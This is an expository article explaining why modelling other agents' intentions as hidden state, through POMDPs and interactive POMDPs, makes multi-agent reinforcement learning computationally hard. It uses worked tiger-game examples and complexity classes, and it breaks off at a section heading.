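# Why modelling other agents' intentions as hidden state makes multi-agent reinforcement learning computationally hard

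## Background: decisions with hidden state, and other agents in the environment

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns how to behave by trying actions and seeing which rewards follow. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share one environment, and each agent's rewards depend on what the others do. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give warehouse robots and self-driving cars among their examples. A self-driving car approaching a junction has to choose its speed before it knows whether the car on its left will stop, and it can observe only the other car's movements.

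An agent can treat another agent's goals, beliefs and plans as a hidden part of the state of the world, and estimate them with the same probability theory that a robot uses to estimate its position from a noisy sensor. This approach seems sound as decision theory, but it requires a great deal of computation, for several separate reasons. These reasons are easier to tell apart after looking at how a single agent handles hidden state.

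### Decisions when the state is visible

The usual model of a single agent's problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$. At each step the agent sees the state, acts and collects a reward, and the state changes. "Markov" means the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action, so an agent that knows the present state gains nothing from remembering earlier states and actions.

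A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward over the horizon, which is the number of future steps the agent plans for. When a task has no natural end, the standard approach is to multiply a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a little below 1, so that the total stays finite. Albrecht and colleagues note that this is equivalent to assuming the process stops with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step. For example, if a Mars rover's battery has a 5% chance of failing after every move, then $\gamma = 0.95$.

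### Hidden state and the tiger game

An agent in an MDP always observes the current state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the example of a robot that cannot, because it moves around an office building whose corridors look alike. The robot may be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models such cases, in which the agent receives an observation after each action but never sees the state itself. It keeps $S$, $A$, $T$ and $R$ and adds a set of possible observations and an observation function $O(s',a,o)$, the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$.

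The tiger game is a small example of a decision with hidden state. It has two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. The agent receives a reward of +10 for opening the prize door and −100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, for a reward of −1, and hears a growl from the tiger's door with probability 0.85 and from the other door with probability 0.15. After the agent opens a door, the game again places the tiger behind a random door.

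A sensible agent remembers what it has heard, but it does not need the whole record. It can keep a belief $b$, a probability for each state, and Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a correctly computed belief contains everything in the past that bears on the present state. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

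The sum predicts how likely each state is after the action, given the old belief. Multiplying by $O(s',a,o)$ then gives more weight to states that make the observation likely and less to the others, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the agent initially believes the tiger is on the left with probability 0.5, then listens and hears a growl from the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction stays at 0.5 for each side. The left state gets $0.85 \times 0.5 = 0.425$ and the right state gets $0.15 \times 0.5 = 0.075$. These add up to 0.5, and dividing each by 0.5 gives an updated belief of 0.85 for the left and 0.15 for the right.

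After one growl from the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$, which is worse than the reward of $-1$ for listening. With a single step left, opening a door is better than listening only when the agent's belief that the tiger is behind the other door exceeds 0.9. A second growl from the left would raise the belief to about 0.97, and opening the right-hand door would then have an expected reward of about $+6.7$. If the second growl came from the right, it would cancel the first and return the belief to 0.5.

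The best policy depends on how many steps remain. With one step left and a belief of 0.5, the agent does best to listen and lose 1. With two steps it listens twice and loses 2, because one growl is never enough evidence to justify opening a door. With three steps it can listen twice, then open a door if the growls agree (74.5% of the time) or listen again if they don't, for an expected total of about +2.7. Kaelbling and colleagues found that, over an unlimited horizon with discounting, the optimal policy starting from a belief of 0.5 is to listen until the agent has heard two more growls from one side than from the other. When they lowered the accuracy of hearing from 85% to 65%, the required lead rose to five.

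The tiger stays put while the agent listens, so that example hardly uses the prediction step. Another of their examples relies on it. A robot is in a row of four cells. The third is a recognisable goal, and the other three look identical. The robot starts with probability 1/3 on each of those three and tries to move east, which succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes it west. If it does not see the goal, its belief becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After another eastward move without seeing the goal, the belief is 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The robot got the same uninformative observation both times, and most of what it learned came from its knowledge of how actions change the state. This part of the update takes a lot of computation when the change depends on another agent's choice.

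### When the environment contains other agents

We study the decision problem of one agent, the modelling agent $i$, in an environment with one other agent, $j$. The next state now depends on both agents' actions, so the transition function becomes $T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_j)$. The agents usually act simultaneously, so $i$ must choose its action without knowing $a_j$.

The cheapest response is to ignore the problem. In independent learning, $i$ runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm and regards $j$ as part of the scenery. With $\pi_j(a_j \mid s)$ for the probability that $j$ takes action $a_j$ in state $s$, the world that $i$ then experiences has the transition function

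$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_j} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_j)$$

If $\pi_j$ never changes, agent $i$ faces an ordinary MDP. If $j$ is also learning, $\pi_j$ changes, and $T_i$ changes with it even though the rules of the environment stay the same. This is called non-stationarity, or the moving target problem. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) illustrates it with rock-paper-scissors. Paper is always the best reply to an opponent that always plays rock, but it stops being the best reply once the opponent adapts. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that an agent's expected return can change even while its own policy and the environment stay fixed, because the other agents have updated their policies.

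Non-stationarity makes it harder to learn from past data. Learning from experience assumes that past experience represents future interactions, and *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links that assumption to stationary environments. In *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) studied experience replay, where the problem is acute. Deep reinforcement learning relies heavily on this technique, in which an agent stores past transitions and trains on them repeatedly. When other agents are also learning, much of the stored data describes opponents or teammates whose behaviour has since changed. In battles between small squads in the video game StarCraft, with a separate learner controlling each unit on one side, plain replay still performed better than no replay. But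 the learners used the data inefficiently, because each was in effect fitting a best response to every policy its teammates had ever had.

Independent learning can succeed in some tasks. Albrecht and colleagues tested it on a grid where two agents collect two items, one of which both agents must collect together. It found the optimal joint behaviour and learned faster than a central learner controlling both agents, because each independent learner had 6 actions to explore per state and the central learner had 36. However, independent learning has no general guarantee of convergence. Existing proofs cover restricted kinds of game, and some of the best known cover only two agents with two actions each.

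### Why infer intentions, and where to put them

Treating another agent as noise also causes a loss unrelated to learning. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) adds a second agent's effects to the tiger game as noise. On each turn, each door opens with probability 0.1 and nothing happens with probability 0.8, so there is a 20% chance that the game has reshuffled the tiger. After one growl, $i$'s belief is 0.85, as before. The possible reshuffle lowers it to $0.8 \times 0.85 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.78$ before the second growl, and a matching growl then raises it to about 0.95 instead of 0.97. Listening is less valuable because earlier evidence becomes less reliable.

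The noise level is an average, though, and $j$ may be quite predictable. Suppose $j$ also listens until it has heard two more growls from one side than the other. Then $j$ never opens a door in the first two turns, so $i$ should give its second growl full weight. On the third turn $j$ opens a door about three times in four, so $i$ should expect what it knows to become out of date. A constant noise level of 20% is too high early on and far too low afterwards. $i$ also cannot correct it from observation because, as Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi point out, an agent with a fixed transition model cannot revise its model of the other agent during repeated play.

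So it helps $i$ to know $j$'s intention, meaning what $j$ is going to do and the goals and beliefs that explain it. Formally, this is either $j$'s policy or $j$'s type, which is the set of beliefs, preferences and abilities that generates the policy. In situations that $j$ has met many times, $i$ can often predict $j$'s action by counting its past actions. Knowing $j$'s goals and beliefs is more useful in new situations. If $i$ knows that $j$ wants the prize and has just heard two growls from the left, $i$ can predict that $j$ will open the right-hand door, even if $i$ has never seen $j$ open a door.

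POMDPs already handle relevant facts that the agent can't observe, so $j$'s intention can be made part of the hidden state. Each hidden state then pairs the physical situation with a hypothesis about $j$, and $i$ keeps a belief over these pairs. When $j$ acts, or when the world changes in a way that $j$'s action would explain, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted it. Agent $i$ needs no new method to decide when to probe $j$'s intention, since a POMDP treats an action that gathers information like any other action. The interactive POMDP of Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi is the fullest version of this idea.

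The same move also solves the moving-target problem in principle. If $i$'s estimates of future reward depend on $j$'s current policy as well as on the physical state, a change in $j$'s policy is a change of state, and the rules governing states can stay fixed. Foerster and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm that does this, hyper Q-learning, in which each agent adds a Bayesian estimate of the others' policies to its own state. They call the result a standard single-agent problem in a "stationary, but much larger, environment". When the other policies are deep neural networks, the naive version would give the learner all of their weights as input, which is infeasible.

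They got around this by adding only two numbers, the training iteration and the current rate of random exploration, which together indicate how far along the other learners were when a stored transition took place. Networks without memory improved greatly. Networks with memory gained less, and nothing at all in the three-against-three battles, apparently because they could already detect experiences from early in training by their teammates' seemingly random moves. This method depends on training all the agents together on a known schedule. An agent that encounters an unfamiliar agent doesn't have these numbers, and has to consider what kind of agent it might be facing.

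### Planning and learning

"Solving" a POMDP can mean planning or learning. In planning, the agent has a complete and correct world model (the functions $T$, $O$ and $R$) and computes a policy from it. Kaelbling and colleagues address this task and explicitly leave aside how the agent acquires the model. In learning, the agent starts without the model and has to find it, or some substitute for it, from experience. Reinforcement learning is normally about this second task. Albrecht and colleagues say the field's most common assumption is that the agent does not know the transition and reward functions in advance.

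In the tiger game, planning means calculating the rule about being two growls ahead from the hearing accuracy (0.85) and the rewards (+10, −100 and −1). A learner would not have those numbers. It would have to open doors to learn that finding the tiger is penalised, and it could estimate its hearing accuracy only by comparing growls with what it later found behind the doors. Learning therefore takes experience as well as computing time. An agent might have ample data but no feasible way to compute a good policy from it, or a fast planner but far too little data.

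Most of the known hardness theorems concern planning, but in general the hardness carries over to learning. Anyone who has a world model can use it as a simulator and run a learning algorithm in it. A learning algorithm that quickly found near-optimal policies in every POMDP would therefore also be a fast approximate planner, so learning is hard wherever approximate planning is hard.

### What "hard" means

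Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no questions by how the resources needed to answer them grow with the length of the input. For a POMDP, the input consists of the tables of probabilities and rewards, a horizon, and a target reward, and the question is whether some policy has an expected total reward of at least the target. Four classes matter here, each containing the ones above it in the table.

| Class | Which questions belong to it | Larger than P? |
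|---|---|---|
| P | An algorithm answers them in polynomial time | – |
| NP | Every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time | Believed, unproved |
| PSPACE | An algorithm answers them with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Believed, unproved |
| NEXP | Every "yes" has a proof, possibly of exponential length, that an algorithm can check in exponential time | Proved |

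The natural way to prove that a good policy exists is to write it out. In a POMDP, however, the right action depends on what the agent has observed so far, so this proof can be very long. For example, a full plan for the tiger game that covers every sequence of growls over 20 steps has 1,048,575 entries. A planner can still explore the plan one branch at a time and reuse its memory, which takes a very long time but little space. This is roughly why finite-horizon POMDP planning is in PSPACE.

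A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for the hard problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. A hard problem is complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. Planning in a finite-horizon POMDP is PSPACE-complete, and planning for a team whose members see different things is NEXP-complete.

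How much these labels establish depends on the last column of the table. The time hierarchy theorem, from the 1960s, shows that some problems can be solved in exponential time but not in polynomial time, which implies that P ≠ NEXP. A NEXP-hard problem therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm. The same is true of PSPACE-hard problems only if P ≠ PSPACE, which nobody has proved. Almost everyone in the field believes it, partly because P = PSPACE would also imply P = NP. Even if P ≠ PSPACE, it follows only that PSPACE-hard problems need more than polynomial time, not that they need exponential time.

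These hardness results concern worst-case running time, which is the longest an algorithm takes on any input of a given length. They rule out an algorithm that is fast on every instance, but many instances may still be easy. For example, the tiger game is a POMDP, and a person can solve the three-step version by hand.

The input itself can also be very large. A POMDP in table form lists every state, and "polynomial" means polynomial in the size of those tables. If describing another agent multiplies the number of states by a million, even a polynomial-time algorithm has to process the larger tables.

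## Adding the other agent to the hidden state

The number of hidden states that $j$ adds depends on what $i$ considers possible about $j$. The smallest useful case has two possibilities. Suppose that in the tiger game $i$ thinks $j$ is either patient and never opens a door, or restless and opens one on 20% of turns regardless of what it has heard. The tiger is on the left or the right, so the game now has four hidden states instead of two, and $i$'s belief consists of four probabilities that add up to 1.

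In the two-player tiger game of Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, $i$ gets evidence about $j$ from creaking doors. If $j$ opens a door while $i$ listens, $i$ hears a creak from that door with probability 0.9. If $j$ listens too, $i$ hears no creak with probability 0.9. Each of the two wrong signals has probability 0.05. A turn without a creak has probability 0.9 if $j$ is patient and always listens, and $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.73$ if $j$ is restless and opens a door on 20% of turns. Ten turns without a creak multiply the odds that $j$ is patient by $(0.9/0.73)^{10}$, or about 8. If $i$ started with even odds, it is now 89% sure that $j$ is patient, and it can put more trust in growls it heard several turns ago.

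### The interactive POMDP

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi generalise this from two descriptions of $j$ to any set of them. Let $S$ be the set of physical states and $M_j$ the set of possible models of $j$. The hidden state becomes an interactive state, which pairs one element of each:

$$IS_i = S \times M_j$$

A model of $j$ has three parts, $m_j = \langle h_j, f_j, O_j \rangle$. The history $h_j$ is what $j$ has observed so far. The policy $f_j$ gives the probability of each of $j$'s actions after every possible history, and $O_j$ gives the probabilities of $j$'s observations. If $j$ listens until it has heard two more growls from one side than from the other, $i$ needs both $f_j$ and $h_j$ to predict what $j$ will do. Usually $i$ doesn't know $h_j$ even when it knows $f_j$, because the two agents hear different growls.

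An interactive POMDP (I-POMDP) for agent $i$ is then

$$\langle IS_i, A, T_i, \Omega_i, O_i, R_i \rangle$$

where $A = A_i \times A_j$ is the set of joint actions, $\Omega_i$ is the set of $i$'s observations, and $T_i$, $O_i$ and $R_i$ are the transition, observation and reward functions. The reward can depend on $j$'s model, so $i$ may care what $j$ believes, but usually only the physical state and the actions matter.

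Solving an I-POMDP gives agent $i$ a best response to its beliefs about $j$. Game theorists more often look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi object that a game can have several equilibria with no clear way to choose among them, and that an equilibrium gives $i$ no guidance if $j$ doesn't follow it. The I-POMDP avoids both problems, but $i$ has to represent and keep revising its models of $j$.

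### Models with and without intentions

A subintentional model predicts $j$'s actions without explaining them. The simplest is the no-information model, which gives every action the same probability. In fictitious play, $i$ assumes that $j$ draws its actions from a fixed but unknown distribution, and estimates it by counting $j$'s past actions. A finite-state controller is more powerful. It has a few internal nodes, each with an action or a distribution over actions, and a rule for moving between nodes after each observation.

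An intentional model starts from $j$'s type, which collects everything $j$ would need to work out its own best action:

$$\theta_j = \langle b_j, A_j, \Omega_j, T_j, O_j, R_j, OC_j \rangle$$

Here $b_j$ is $j$'s belief, and the optimality criterion $OC_j$ specifies how $j$ adds up rewards over time, for example over three steps or with a discount. Everything in the type except the belief is the frame, written $\hat\theta_j$, so $\theta_j = \langle b_j, \hat\theta_j \rangle$. In the tiger game, the frame includes $j$'s hearing accuracy of 85%, its rewards and its horizon, and $b_j$ is the probability that the tiger is on the left. The idea of a type comes from game theory, and Albrecht and Stone's *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) traces it to John Harsanyi's 1967 work on games whose players are uncertain about one another.

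To turn a type into a prediction, $i$ assumes that $j$ is rational. It computes $j$'s optimal actions, gives each of them equal probability and gives all others zero. This makes intentional models useful in new situations, where a subintentional model fitted to old behaviour may fail. But $i$ has to solve $j$'s decision problem, which is itself a POMDP, and the prediction may still be wrong if $j$ is less than rational. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi suggest that a fuller type could include $j$'s processor speed and memory, which would make predictions more accurate but add complexity. $b_j$ may also include beliefs about $i$, which leads to nested beliefs.

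Some applications omit most of the frame. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Intentions in Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (2025), for example, a language-model agent keeps a belief only over its conversation partner's possible goals.

### Two assumptions that keep the tables small

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that $i$'s actions cannot directly change $j$'s model and that $i$'s observations cannot directly reveal it, because they treat $j$ as autonomous. Both would be possible if the model were an ordinary part of the state.

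The first assumption, model non-manipulability, is that no agent's action directly changes another agent's model. $i$ can still influence what $j$ believes, but only by changing the environment in a way that $j$ observes. $T_i$ therefore needs to cover only physical states. Suppose there are 10 physical states, 1,000 models of $j$, and 4 actions for each agent. This gives 10,000 interactive states and 16 joint actions, so a transition table over interactive states would need $10{,}000 \times 10{,}000 \times 16 = 1.6$ billion entries. A table over physical states needs $10 \times 10 \times 16 = 1{,}600$. Changes in $j$'s model need no separate table, because $j$'s frame stays fixed and its belief changes only through its own observations, according to rules that the model already contains.

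The second assumption is model non-observability, which means that no agent observes another's model directly. The probability of a growl or a creak then depends on where the tiger is and what both agents did, but not on $j$'s model. With five possible observations, the table for $O_i$ shrinks from 800,000 entries to 800. The assumption is also why $i$ has to infer $j$'s model, since $i$ can learn about $j$ only from the effects of $j$'s actions.

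Both assumptions are less restrictive than they may look. If $i$ can cover $j$'s camera, for instance, the modeller can include the camera's state in $S$. *Active Deception using Factored Interactive POMDPs to Recognize Cyber Attacker's Intent* (2020) keeps both assumptions even though its defender can mislead an intruder through what the intruder sees. But the assumptions only make the tables smaller. In the example above, $i$'s belief still consists of 10,000 probabilities.

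### What the noise model loses

Agent $i$ can save computation by leaving the state as $S$ and treating $j$ as noise, as in the noisy tiger game, where each door opens with probability 0.1 on every turn. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi derived that number from an intentional model. They assumed that $i$ knows nothing about $j$'s belief, so every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. With one step left, $j$ opens a door only if it is more than 90% sure that the tiger is behind the other one, so it opens each door with probability 0.1. The noise model is a sensible prediction for that one turn, but $i$ uses the same probabilities on every other turn too.

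The noise model quickly becomes inaccurate. In a three-turn game, $i$ might listen on the first turn and hear a growl from the left and no creak. If $i$ models $j$'s beliefs, it can work out what $j$ has probably heard. It then predicts that $j$ will open the left door with probability 0.009, listen with probability 0.966 and open the right door with probability 0.025. The chance of a reshuffle is therefore about 3%, but under the noise model it is still 20%.

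The inflated figure limits how much $i$ can learn about the tiger. Under the noise model, no number of growls from the left can raise $i$'s belief that the tiger is there above about 0.977. At that level, the possible reshuffle before each growl lowers the belief as much as the growl raises it. Without the noise, the belief would approach 1.

It also changes what $i$ does. With three turns left, an agent alone in the game never gains by opening a door first, because it would then have to listen twice, for −2. If it listened twice and then opened the same door, it would have the same expected total, and it would have two more growls to help it choose. Under the noise model, waiting is risky because the evidence becomes less reliable over time. In the policy that Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi computed, $i$ opens a door at once if the probability it assigns to the tiger's position is above 0.955.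 Suppose that probability is 0.96 and $j$ is patient. Opening at once then has an expected total of 3.6 over the three turns, compared with 6.2 for the best policy.

Because the noise model is fixed, even a hundred turns without a creak would not correct this mistake. If $i$ models $j$, it concludes from a single creak that the tiger has probably moved, and that $j$ has lost its own information and won't open a door for the next two turns. Two growls from the same side are then enough for $i$ to open the other door, even if it believed before the creak that the tiger was behind that door.

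Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compared the expected rewards under the two approaches. With one step left, the rewards are identical. With two steps, the I-POMDP does better because $i$ takes into account that $j$ also has fewer steps left. With three steps, the gap is larger because $i$ also tracks $j$'s beliefs. These expected rewards are calculated from $i$'s own model, not measured in play against a real opponent. The comparison also assumes that $i$ knows everything about $j$ except $j$'s belief, so it provides little evidence about how well $i$ would do with an inaccurate model of $j$.

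### How large the set of models can be

An I-POMDP reduces to an ordinary finite POMDP if $M_j$ is finite and updating a model in $M_j$ always gives a model in $M_j$. Agent $i$ can then combine its prediction of $j$'s action, the change in the physical state and the change in $j$'s model into one transition table over $IS_i$, and run any standard POMDP algorithm. If $i$'s observations depend on $j$'s action, as creaks do, each state also has to record $j$'s last action. The table below orders some choices of $M_j$ by size, using small examples.

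| Possible models of $j$ | Number of models | Ordinary finite POMDP? |
|---|---|---|
| One known policy | 1 | Yes, if its memory is finite |
| A short list of such policies | A handful | Yes |
| All deterministic memoryless policies (10 states, 4 actions) | 1,048,576 | Yes, but large |
| All deterministic five-node controllers (tiger game) | 2,373,046,875 | Yes, but very large |
| All deterministic history-dependent policies (tiger game, 20 turns) | About $10^{500{,}297}$ | Only on paper |
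| All computable policies | Countably infinite | No |
| All intentional types | Uncountable | No |

If $j$ has only one possible policy and $i$ knows it, $i$ doesn't need to learn what kind of agent $j$ is. If that policy is memoryless, meaning that $j$'s choice depends only on the current state, $i$ can include it in the transition probabilities without any loss. If $j$ has a memory, $i$ still has to track it. For example, the $j$ that listens until one side is two growls ahead has five possible conditions: a lead of −1, 0 or +1, or being about to open the left or the right door. Combined with the tiger's two positions, these make ten states.

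A short list is the usual choice in practice. Albrecht and Stone call the approach type-based reasoning, though their "types" can be any complete specification of behaviour. An expert can write the list, or $i$ can learn it from earlier encounters with other agents. *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026) builds one by starting with a simple policy for each side and repeatedly computing best responses, up to a chosen level $K$. This gives $K+1$ opponent policies, all fixed before play begins. If $j$'s true behaviour is on the list, $i$ often needs only a few observations to identify it.

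However, Doshi and Zeng point out that modellers bound the set of candidate models arbitrarily and may exclude the true one. How much this matters depends on how close the nearest model in the set is to the true one. Albrecht and Stone describe experiments by Barrett and colleagues in a grid-world pursuit game, in which the agent could do well without the true model as long as its set included a sufficiently similar one.

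Agent $i$ could instead allow for every deterministic memoryless policy. If $j$ chooses one of 4 actions in each of 10 states, there are $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ such policies, and pairing each with each state gives 10,485,760 interactive states. If $i$ sees every state and action, and initially treats $j$'s choices in different states as independent, it can keep ten separate distributions over four actions (40 numbers) instead of one distribution over all the policies. If $j$ may also randomise, the policies form a continuum and the POMDP is no longer finite, but counting $j$'s actions in each state can still be enough when $i$ sees them all.

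Controllers add memory, which makes the numbers rise steeply. A deterministic controller with $n$ nodes has an action for each node and a next node for each combination of node and observation, so there are $|A_j|^n \times n^{n|\Omega_j|}$ possible controllers. In the tiger game, with three actions and two possible growls, five nodes give $3^5 \times 5^{10}$, or about 2.4 billion. The two-growls-ahead rule is one of these. Many of these controllers behave identically, since renumbering the nodes doesn't change behaviour, but a planner that works from a full table would still have to list them all.

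Panella and Gmytrasiewicz (2016), in *Bayesian Learning of Other Agents' Finite Controllers for Interactive POMDPs*, went further and set no limit on the number of nodes, which makes the set of possible controllers infinite. They used random sampling to find a finite collection of controllers that fitted $i$'s observations, and planned with those, which allows standard POMDP algorithms to be used. They warn that the state space can still be very large even for simple problems, and they used a planner that runs simulations instead of working through the whole table.

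The most general policies give a separate instruction for every possible history. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) defines a policy as a function that maps each history of observations and actions, up to the horizon, to a distribution over actions. A deterministic policy of this kind for $H$ turns of the tiger game has $2^H - 1$ entries, so there are $3^{2^H-1}$ such policies. This gives 2,187 policies for three turns and about 618 trillion for five. For twenty turns, the number of policies has about half a million digits.

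With no limit on the number of turns, even the deterministic policies are uncountable. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi require $f_j$ to be computable, which leaves a countably infinite set of policies, since there are only countably many computer programs. This set includes the policies of agents that learn, because a learner's behaviour is also a function of its history.

Intentional types are even more numerous. Even if $i$ knows $j$'s frame, $j$'s belief $b_j$ in the tiger game can be any number from 0 to 1, so $i$ needs a probability density over that interval for each position of the tiger. Uncertainty about $j$'s rewards adds more continuous dimensions. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi note that, because there are uncountably many types, many of them correspond to no computable model.

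One way to make the set finite again is to allow $j$ only a few initial beliefs and include every belief it could reach from them. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) describes an earlier planner that does this, and notes that the set of reachable beliefs grows exponentially with the horizon. Doshi, Zeng and Chen's *Graphical Models for Interactive POMDPs* reports the same growth in the number of candidate models, and limits it by clustering similar models and keeping a fixed number of representatives.

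How fast the set grows depends on whether different histories lead to the same belief. If $j$ thinks it is alone in the tiger game, only the difference between the number of growls from the left and from the right matters, so twenty growls can produce only 21 different beliefs. If $j$ treats $i$ as 20% noise, the order of the growls matters too. After a growl from the left and then one from the right, $j$ believes the tiger is on the left with probability 0.38. In the reverse order, the probability is 0.62. Twenty growls can then produce up to 1,048,576 different beliefs.

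*NestRL* (2026), a paper on robots working with people, starts from the same state space, which combines $S$ with models of the human partner. To make learning tractable, it represents beliefs over that space as learned vectors.

### Several other agents

With more than one other agent, the state needs a model of each. For $N$ agents in total, the interactive state space is

$$IS_i = S \times M_1 \times M_2 \times \cdots \times M_{N-1}$$

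where the $M$'s are the model sets of the $N-1$ others. *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (2015) uses this form, with a model for every partner. Three other agents with a list of five policies each have 125 combinations. If each could have any of the 1,048,576 memoryless policies, there would be about $1.15 \times 10^{18}$ combinations for every physical state.

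Keeping a separate belief about each agent would take $i$ much less computation. Separate beliefs are exact if the agents choose independently, $i$'s initial beliefs about them are independent, and $i$ sees everything they observe and do. They stop being exact when $i$ sees only the combined effect of the agents' actions. If $i$ hears a door creak and doesn't know which of two agents opened it, evidence that one of them is restless makes it less likely that the other was responsible. Separate beliefs would lose this dependence between the two agents.

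## Updating beliefs about the other agent

An agent alone in the tiger game can update its belief with a few multiplications. In an I-POMDP, agent $i$ also has to update its belief about $j$, usually without seeing $j$'s actions or observations. It has to work out both from its models of $j$, and most of the extra computation goes into this.

### The update, term by term

Suppose $i$ holds a belief $b_i$ over interactive states, takes action $a_i$ and observes $o_i$. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi prove that the new probability of a physical state $s'$ paired with a model $m_j'$ is

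$$b_i'(s', m_j') = \beta \sum_{s,\,m_j} b_i(s,m_j) \sum_{a_j} \Pr(a_j \mid m_j)\, T_i(s' \mid s,a_i,a_j)\, O_i(s',a_i,a_j,o_i) \sum_{o_j} O_j(s',a_i,a_j,o_j)\, \tau(m_j,a_j,o_j,m_j')$$

where $\beta$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Agent $i$ starts from each pair $(s, m_j)$ that it considers possible. It predicts $j$'s action from the model, using $\Pr(a_j \mid m_j)$, and then the new physical state from both agents' actions, using $T_i$. Finally, it uses $O_i$ to give more weight to the combinations that make its own observation likely. In the tiger game, these observations are the growls and creaks.

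The last sum is over $j$'s possible observations. Because $i$ doesn't know what $j$ observed, it considers every $o_j$ and weights each by its probability $O_j$. The factor $\tau$ is 1 if $j$'s model would change from $m_j$ to $m_j'$ after $a_j$ and $o_j$, and 0 otherwise. If $m_j$ is intentional, finding $m_j'$ means applying Bayes' rule to $j$'s belief, so $i$'s belief update contains a belief update for $j$. If $m_j$ is a finite-state controller, it only moves to its next node.

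With 10 physical states, 1,000 models of $j$, and 4 actions and 5 observations for $j$, these sums have up to $10 \times 10 \times 1{,}000 \times 4 \times 5 = 2$ million terms, compared with 100 for the update in a POMDP with 10 states. If $i$ could see both $j$'s action and observation, the two inner sums would shrink to one term each, leaving up to 100,000 terms in total.

### Predicting an action by solving j's problem

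The update takes more computation than the number of terms suggests, because when $m_j$ is intentional, computing $\Pr(a_j \mid m_j)$ requires solving $j$'s own decision problem. That requires planning ahead, since $j$'s best action now depends on what it can do later.

Suppose $j$ thinks it is alone and is 95% sure that the tiger is on the left. On its last turn, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of $0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 100 = 4.5$, so $j$ opens it. With two turns left, opening the door and then listening has an expected total reward of 3.5. If $j$ listens first, and then opens the right-hand door only if it hears a growl from the left, the expected total is about 6.1, so $j$ listens. Because $j$'s action depends on how many turns are left, even with the same belief and rewards, $i$ has to solve $j$'s POMDP over $j$'s whole remaining horizon to predict even one action.

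An ordinary belief update takes polynomial time in the size of the tables. The interactive update also requires solving a planning problem, and finite-horizon POMDP planning is PSPACE-complete. Agent $i$ must predict $j$'s actions under every intentional model it considers possible. It can save work by solving $j$'s problem once for all of $j$'s beliefs and storing the result, but it must still do this for each possible frame. If $j$ also models $i$, each of these problems contains further planning problems.

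### One turn of the two-player tiger game

For example, suppose agent $j$ is short-sighted and maximises only its next reward on each turn, so it opens a door when it is more than 90% sure that the tiger is behind the other one. Agent $i$ considers two models of $j$. In the first, $j$ assigns probability 0.5 to the tiger being on the left, so it listens. In the second, $j$ assigns this probability 0.95, so it opens the right-hand door. Agent $i$ considers the two models equally likely and, independently, the tiger's two positions equally likely, so each of the four interactive states has probability 0.25.

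Agent $i$ listens and hears a growl from the left and no creak. Under the listening model, silence has probability 0.9. Under the opening model, it has probability 0.05. The growl doesn't favour either model, because the tiger is equally likely to be on either side in both cases: if $j$ listens, the tiger stays where it was, and if $j$ opens a door, the game places it at random. The unnormalised weights are

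$$0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.225 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.5 \times 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.0125$$

so the listening model now has probability $0.225/0.2375$, or about 0.947. A creak from the right would have given the opening model the same probability. A creak from the left is equally unlikely under both models and would have left the odds even.

Next, $i$ works out how $j$'s belief has changed. Assume for now that $j$ attends only to growls. If $j$ listened, its belief is now 0.85 or 0.15, depending on which growl it heard. If it opened a door, it knows that the game has placed the tiger at random, so its belief is 0.5 whatever it heard. Two models have become three:

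| $j$'s belief that the tiger is on the left | Tiger on the left | Tiger on the right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.684 | 0.021 | 0.706 |
| 0.15 | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.242 |
| 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.008 | 0.053 |
| Total | 0.850 | 0.150 | 1 |

(The entries are rounded.) $i$'s belief about the tiger is 0.85, the same as if it had been alone. The growl it heard is also evidence about $j$'s belief, because both agents hear the same tiger and $j$ has probably heard a growl from the left too. The table therefore needs a probability for each combination of the tiger's position and $j$'s belief, since evidence about one is now evidence about the other.

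### How the set of models grows

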